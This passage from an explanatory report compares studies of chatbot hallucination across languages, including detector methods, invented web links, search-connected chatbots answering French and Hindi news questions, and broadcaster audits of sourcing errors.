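Obaid ul Islam and colleagues reached a different conclusion with 11 open models from six families. They asked the models more than 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles in thirty languages, then used a detector to estimate the share of tokens in each answer that were part of an error. Each model's average share was between 7% and 12%.

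The lowest rate was 5.8%, in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles. The highest was 16.8%, in Hebrew. Across the thirty languages, the rates did not correlate with either a language's share of Common Crawl or the number of articles in its Wikipedia.

Models that supported more languages had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.88. But the reported p-value of 0.049 corresponds to only five data points, so one unusual model family could have produced much of the trend. EuroLLM supports 35 languages and Gemma officially supports only English, but they also differ in many other ways.

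Small models' limited capacity might explain such a trend, since a model that learns more languages may retain less about each subject. Consistent with this, the gap between the smaller and larger models widened as the number of supported languages rose. However, the largest model in the study had only nine billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

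### Errors when the answer is in the text

In a third study, *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models a passage from Wikipedia and a question whose answer appeared in it word for word, so the models did not need to remember the facts. A detector then flagged anything in a model's answer that the passage did not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one such error.

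| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worst in every language, and 60% of its Icelandic answers contained an error. The two largest models had errors in fewer than a fifth of their Icelandic answers, but that was still several times their rate in English.

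Thoresen and Smart did not test French, but German is probably a better guide to it than Icelandic is, since German and French both have a lot of text online. For every model except the smallest, the German rate was only 2 to 5 points above the English rate.

### False news claims in French and English

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on false news claims in seven languages, with separate figures for French and English (*AI's Multilingual Failure*, 2025). A response counted as a failure if it contained a false claim or did not answer the question, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation.

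| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% |
| Chinese | 51.3% |
| Spanish | 48.0% |
| German | 43.3% |
| English | 43.0% |
| Italian | 38.7% |
| French | 34.3% |

French had the lowest failure rate, almost 9 points below English. Italian was also below English, and German was practically level with it. The six non-English languages averaged 45.1%, only about 2 points above English, although NewsGuard introduces the results by saying that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English.

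All the percentages are consistent with 300 responses per language, thirty from each chatbot. If the responses were independent, the French advantage over English would be between 1 and 16 points. The true uncertainty is greater because the chatbots answered questions about the same claims. Declining to answer also counted as a failure, although in a test of references it would keep a chatbot from inventing one.

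NewsGuard attributes the differences to the sources available in each language. It argues that chatbots favour whatever is most widely available, whether or not it is credible, and so do badly in languages where state media dominate. NewsGuard licenses its reliability data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But the explanation would account for the high failure rate in Chinese despite the very large amount of text in that language.

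These results date from February 2025. The 2026 comparison of medical diagnoses in French and English also found little or no difference for some models, so French users do not always get worse answers.

### Why do the results conflict?

Answer length matters if a study counts errors per answer. In the test of biographies, English answers contained more statements than those in smaller languages. Multiplying the average number of statements by the share that English Wikipedia did not support gives a rough count of unsupported statements per answer.

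| Language group | Statements per biography | Share unsupported | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 28.2% | 23 |
| High | 73 | 30.7% | 22 |
| Medium | 59 | 38.7% | 23 |
| Low | 34 | 52.4% | 18 |

An English biography would therefore have contained slightly more unsupported statements than one in the low group, even though each English statement was more likely to be right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found more total errors in languages where the models wrote longer answers. But their error rates accounted for length and had almost no correlation with it (−0.05), so length is unlikely to explain why they found no gap between languages.

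Checking answers against Wikipedia can itself create a gap between languages. When Chataigner and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia in the same language instead of English Wikipedia, the English score hardly changed, but the score for the group that includes French fell by 10.8 points, even though the biographies were no less accurate. A true statement can fail the check because the French article is shorter than the English one. Similarly, a real French book can fail a check against an incomplete catalogue.

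The model that did the checking may also have been worse at reading other languages. It was not fully reliable even in English, since it typically scored English Wikipedia articles between 90% and 100% when it compared each one with itself.

Detectors can distort the results in either direction. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained theirs on about 30,000 English examples that they had machine-translated into the other languages. To correct for its mistakes, they used the formula

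estimated error rate = share of tokens flagged × precision ÷ recall.

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. If the detector flags 10% of tokens with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, the estimated error rate is 13.3%. If the true precision in that language were only 50%, the rate would be 8.3%.

For most languages, the researchers estimated precision and recall from answers in which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. They had people mark errors in five languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. In German, the detector scored 89.5 out of 100 on GPT-4's labels but 65.0 on human labels.

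The final error rates were less sensitive to this problem than the detector's scores. Across three models and these five languages, the rates based on GPT-4's labels and those based on human labels correlated at 0.83. For Llama's Arabic answers, for example, the two estimates were 9.2% and 10.2%. But the researchers had no human labels for Sindhi or Hebrew, the languages with the lowest and highest rates, or for any other language with as little text as Sindhi.

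The detector that Thoresen and Smart used may have exaggerated the gap. They point out that it could raise more false alarms in smaller languages, where its training data were less reliable. Tokenizers also tend to split words in these languages into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to flag something. But false alarms seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1–3% in English and 18–27% in Icelandic for the four larger models.

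The questions also differed in difficulty. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew each language's questions from its own Wikipedia, using only fairly long articles that several people had edited. In a small Wikipedia, such articles may mostly cover well-known subjects, while a large one has many detailed articles on obscure subjects. Sindhi's error rate could therefore be low because its questions were easier.

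Asking about the same people in every language avoids this problem but creates another. Americans and English speakers were heavily overrepresented among the 485 people in the biography test, so more had probably been written about many of them in English than in Tamil. A set of people famous mainly in India might have produced a smaller gap.

Translating the questions does not make them equally difficult either. Tambouratzis, of the Athena Research Centre in Greece, asked ChatGPT the same historical questions in six languages, including French and Greek. Several were about the sinking of the Greek warship *Elli* in 1940. The ship appears far more often in Greek texts than in French ones, so the same question might be easier for a model in Greek.

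*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) describes a more uniform dataset in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The researchers machine-translated English answers and summaries, then removed poor translations by hand. They used a model to insert three types of error. This allows a closer comparison between languages, but the dataset contains only errors a model was told to make, and none of the text was originally written in Arabic, Hindi or Turkish.

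### What do these results mean for the density explanation?

None of these evaluations measured how often the training data mention each work, so they cannot confirm or refute the idea that French references fail because each French work is mentioned less often. The results from thirty languages are evidence against the simpler idea that less text in a language always means more errors. They don't rule out the first idea, because a language with little text can still have many mentions per work if it has few works.

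The biographies are also a poor test of density. Everyone in the study had a Wikipedia article in all 19 languages, and few scholarly works are as well known as these people. Learning from English texts also helps a model with famous people, but not with French articles that those texts never mention, so the gap could be much larger for French references.

The reading test shows that a language can have a high error rate even when the number of mentions makes no difference. The Icelandic passages contained the answers, but the models still often added something the passages did not support. Weak reading or writing skills could also add to errors in references, but the German results suggest this effect would be small in French, at least for larger models.

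NewsGuard's explanation concerns the quality of the text, which density does not measure. A chatbot can become more likely to repeat a false claim as more websites publish it. The same could happen with references if people publish ones that a chatbot invented and later models learn from them. A nonexistent work could then have more mentions than a real but obscure one.

A general weakness in French is unlikely to explain most of the 63-point gap that Las Vergnas found. Compared with English, French did about 9 points better on news claims, and the language group that includes French did between 2.5 and 12 points worse on biographies, depending on the measure. These figures are not directly comparable with his, because he tested an older model on a different task. The likelier causes of the gap are specific to references, such as fewer mentions of each French work.

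## What changes when the chatbot can search the web?

A chatbot that searches the web can cite works that its training data never mentioned. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most of the links these chatbots gave led to real pages, but some pointed to pages that had apparently never existed. On questions about the news, the usual failure was to miss the right source or rely on a different one.

### How a search-connected chatbot answers

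The model first turns the user's request into one or more search queries. If someone asks in French about school closures in rural Quebec, the model may search in French, English or both, and an English query will mostly bring up English pages. The subject also affects the search, because the queries need to include the terms that specialists use.

When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, usually with extracts. It can only return pages it has indexed, and some publishers block AI companies' crawlers or keep their articles behind a paywall. The engine has less to find in a small field with few open pages.

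Next, the model writes its answer with the retrieved text in its input, and it can mix information from that text with information from its training.

Finally, the system attaches links. Some systems only allow links to pages the model has opened, which rules out invented addresses. Others may let the model write the address itself, so it can produce one that looks plausible but doesn't exist.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Grok 4 answered a French question incorrectly. The researchers asked how much land Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered there from 1813. The question came from an article by BBC Afrique, the BBC's French-language service for Africa, which gave the figure as about 2.02 hectares. Grok reasoned in English and answered 141 hectares,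 citing Wikipedia, the US National Park Service and the journal archive JSTOR, but no French source.

Language was only part of the problem. Grok had apparently found the right figure in English, since its reasoning included an 1813 grant of 5 acres (2.02 hectares), but it used a second grant of 350 acres instead.

### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links instead of titles. Their program tried to open each link and counted it as dead if the server did not respond or returned an error, except for the error code that sites use to block automated visitors, because pages that return that code nearly always exist.

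The program then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link had expired. If it had none, the researchers treated the link as invented:

invented links = dead links − expired links.

For example, 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's Deep Research were dead. The archive had copies of the pages for 6.6% of all links, so the other 3.5% were apparently invented. The table shows six of the ten systems in this part of the study.

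| System | Dead | Expired | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, between 3% and 13% of links had apparently never existed. The number of such links per answer varied much more, because the two systems that write long research reports cite so many pages. Gemini's Deep Research gave about 113 links per report, so a typical report would have contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two would have been invented.

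These figures measure problems with links, not how often the cited references don't exist. A chatbot can cite a real article and attach a bad link, which may be why OpenAI's Deep Research had some invented links here but no nonexistent references in the 2025 physics study. A chatbot can also attach a working link to a page unrelated to the claim.

The archive is also incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it will count as invented. This could happen more often in languages that the archive covers less well. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but this error raises them.

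Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o with search, had no expired links among 1,421. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models may have written addresses without basing them on search results, since a real search index always contains some outdated pages. Tracking codes could also explain the result. Suzgun and colleagues found that some links in their test ended in a code naming OpenAI. If the links in Rao's test had the same code and the program didn't remove it, the archive might have had no copy under that exact address, and expired pages would have looked invented.

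All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the requests were in Chinese and English. Rao and colleagues did not compare the two languages, so their results cannot show whether a French request or a French source makes an invented link more likely.

### Dead links by subject

In a second test, Rao and colleagues asked three newer models English questions from 32 fields and collected 168,021 links. The table gives the share of dead links in six fields.

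| Field | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.7% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Medicine | 7.1% | 5.3% | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| Literature | 11.6% | 7.3% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| History | 10.1% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Engineering and technology | 7.2% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Business | 6.6% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Claude's rates varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues describe medicine as a problem for all three models, but GPT-5.1's rate there was below its average of 8.5%. All three models had high rates in theology.

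The researchers took these links from the records of each model's search tool, so the models probably did not write the addresses themselves. Most of the dead links therefore likely point to pages that have moved or closed. In earlier tests, thinly covered fields did worst, but here the differences between fields probably reflect mainly how well each field's web pages are maintained. Medicine is well covered, but health organisations often reorganise their sites and replace old guidance.

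Real pages can still be poor sources. In the same records, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to the discussion site Reddit, even though the instructions were to use academic or scholarly sources.

### Checking the links before answering

Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and reports whether it works, has expired or was probably invented. The models could run it while preparing an answer and replace any link that failed. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell below 1% for every model.

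| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The starting rates differ from those in the full test because urlhealth applies a different rule and the researchers used only a fifth of the questions.

The last column shows links the tool couldn't classify because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from the original answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same is true of the corrected answers, another 1% to 2% of all links were dead but the tool didn't detect them.

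The model also has to act on the result. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

A link checker should be fairer to French sources than a title search, because it doesn't compare spellings or depend on a catalogue. It treats a working French page the same as a working English one. However, it doesn't show whether the page is the best source or whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

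### Why did search make no difference in one test?

Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from search when they asked 13 models for references in computing. On average, 52.7% of references failed the check with search off and 54.8% with it on.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
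| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Many of the models seem not to have looked up the references. For nine of the 13, the rate changed by less than one percentage point, and a model that searches for papers and copies their details should not go on inventing 87% of its references. This weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the errors reflect a basic limit in what the models know about publications.

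The researchers turned on search through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and note that this may not reproduce each company's own search system. They turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two, and either could have caused GPT-5's worse result.

The same doubt applies to a smaller experiment in which the models had search switched on and judged whether 100 references were real, as half of them were. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing, and they rejected 70% of the real references. Switching search on does not guarantee that the chatbot has searched for each reference.

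### French and Hindi news questions

The best evidence on language comes from the news test by Suzgun and colleagues. For two weeks in February 2026, they took articles from six regional BBC services and had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles. Six chatbots then answered all 2,100 questions with search on, usually within a day of the articles' publication. The events were too recent to be in the chatbots' training data.

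| BBC service | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| US and Canada (English) | 91.3% |
| Turkish | 90.0% |
| Russian | 89.9% |
| Arabic | 89.2% |
| Afrique (French) | 88.9% |
| Hindi | 79.3% |

French was 2.4 points below English, while Hindi was 12 points below. The next table separates the chatbots.

| Chatbot | English | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
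| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 54.6% |

All six chatbots did slightly worse in French than in English. But they all answered the same 350 French questions, so a few unusually hard ones could have lowered every score. Only Claude's gap, about 5 points, is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

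These scores are also higher than a user should expect. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy across all languages fell by 16 to 17 points.

When the researchers ran the questions with search off, GPT-5 scored about 60% in Hindi and 58% in English. With search on, it gained about 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. Almost the whole gap appeared when the model began to search, so weak Hindi skills do not seem to explain the Hindi result. Some of the gap may come from the questions, because BBC Hindi covers more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots scored lower on in every language.

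Most of the errors occurred because the chatbot hadn't found the right source. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 38.8% to a failure to find relevant material and 32.7% to a source on the same subject that gave different details. The chatbot found the right source but misread it in only 3.3% of cases.

Different details from another source caused 39.5% of the errors in French, a larger share than in the six languages together. But French had fewer errors, so this type affected about 4% of all French answers, compared with about 8% of Hindi ones.

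A "wrong" answer of this kind may be true. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English maritime sources put the figure at 10–12%. The test counted only the BBC's figure as correct.

### Do chatbots prefer English sources?

When the chatbots answered questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions. Suzgun and colleagues think the search systems find English pages on the same topic and the models then answer from those pages.

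However, English Wikipedia received only 3.1% of the citations in Hindi answers, and Aaj Tak, a mainly Hindi outlet, received 2.2%. The rest went to many other sites. A single English site can come first even if most of the citations are to Hindi pages, because Hindi news is spread over many outlets.

The citation counts are also of little use for assessing the two Gemini models, which did best in Hindi, because many of their links were redirects through a Google address that hid the destination site.

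Location may also have played a part. The researchers sent every request from servers in the United States, where a search engine may rank English pages higher than it would in Delhi or Dakar. They list several other possible causes, including a lack of coverage in the local language, a ranking system that favours English and models that write their queries in English, but they could not separate the effects of these causes in their test.

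To show a preference for English pages, an experiment would need pairs of pages, one in each language, that answer the question equally well. The researcher could then see which page the chatbot used and whether that changed with the language of the request. The BBC questions had no such pairs, so a chatbot may have cited an English page only because it found nothing suitable in Hindi.

### Sourcing errors in fourteen languages

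Journalists at public broadcasters checked whether sources supported the chatbots' answers and found problems at much higher rates. They did this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

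The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the 2,709 answers, meaning that the answer gave no source, described a source wrongly or cited a page that did not support the claim. Gemini had such a problem in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

These figures combine all 14 languages, but the BBC's results allow a rough comparison with English. In those results, 47% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 10–15% for each of the other three chatbots. If each chatbot contributed the same number of answers, the BBC's overall rate would be about 20%, well below the combined 31%. Only one answer in the BBC's set had no direct link, but missing links remained a problem for other broadcasters and languages.

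Language may explain part of that difference, but the BBC also included some questions of its own, and its journalists may have been more lenient or its website easier to search. Three of the other broadcasters, Radio France, Radio-Canada and Belgium's RTBF, work in French. They contributed at most 360 of the answers, so the overall figure is a poor guide to results in French.

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the chatbot's answer. In one of Radio France's examples, Gemini was asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and it quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news. Its link would have passed a link checker, but it led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

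Chatbots also invented links. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer in which ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's "Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the official policy exists. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* (2025), Copilot and Gemini also produced believable links to pages that did not exist.

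The companies have since replaced these versions. In the February 2026 test, Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one link in 98.3% of its answers and was the most accurate of the six chatbots. But the test did not measure whether each link supported the answer, so it cannot show how much Gemini's sourcing had improved.

### From invented works to missing ones

Search seems to shift the problem from citing nonexistent works to failing to find real ones, although chatbots still invent some links. In the BBC test, failing to find the right source caused many more errors than misreading it. The shift towards English sources is less certain. Hindi shows signs of it, but the evidence for French is only a small gap in accuracy and a few individual cases.

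News may also be an easy test for French. Many outlets report the same event, so a chatbot that misses the BBC Afrique article can often find the answer elsewhere. But if someone needs a particular French scholarly article, such as one from 2014 on rural schools in Quebec, and the search engine has not indexed it, an English article on the same subject will not help.

The nonexistence rate would not measure this kind of failure. Suppose there are 12 good French works and 40 good English ones on a subject, and a chatbot lists ten real works, nine of them in English. Its nonexistence rate is zero, but it has found only one of the 12 French works. Measuring the omission requires a list of the works the chatbot should have found, and compiling that list is much harder than checking the works it gave.

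Users also can't tell from a list of real English works that French ones are missing, although they can look up any reference that seems suspicious. Anyone who needs French works can ask for them explicitly, and should also search a French source such as Érudit or HAL directly.
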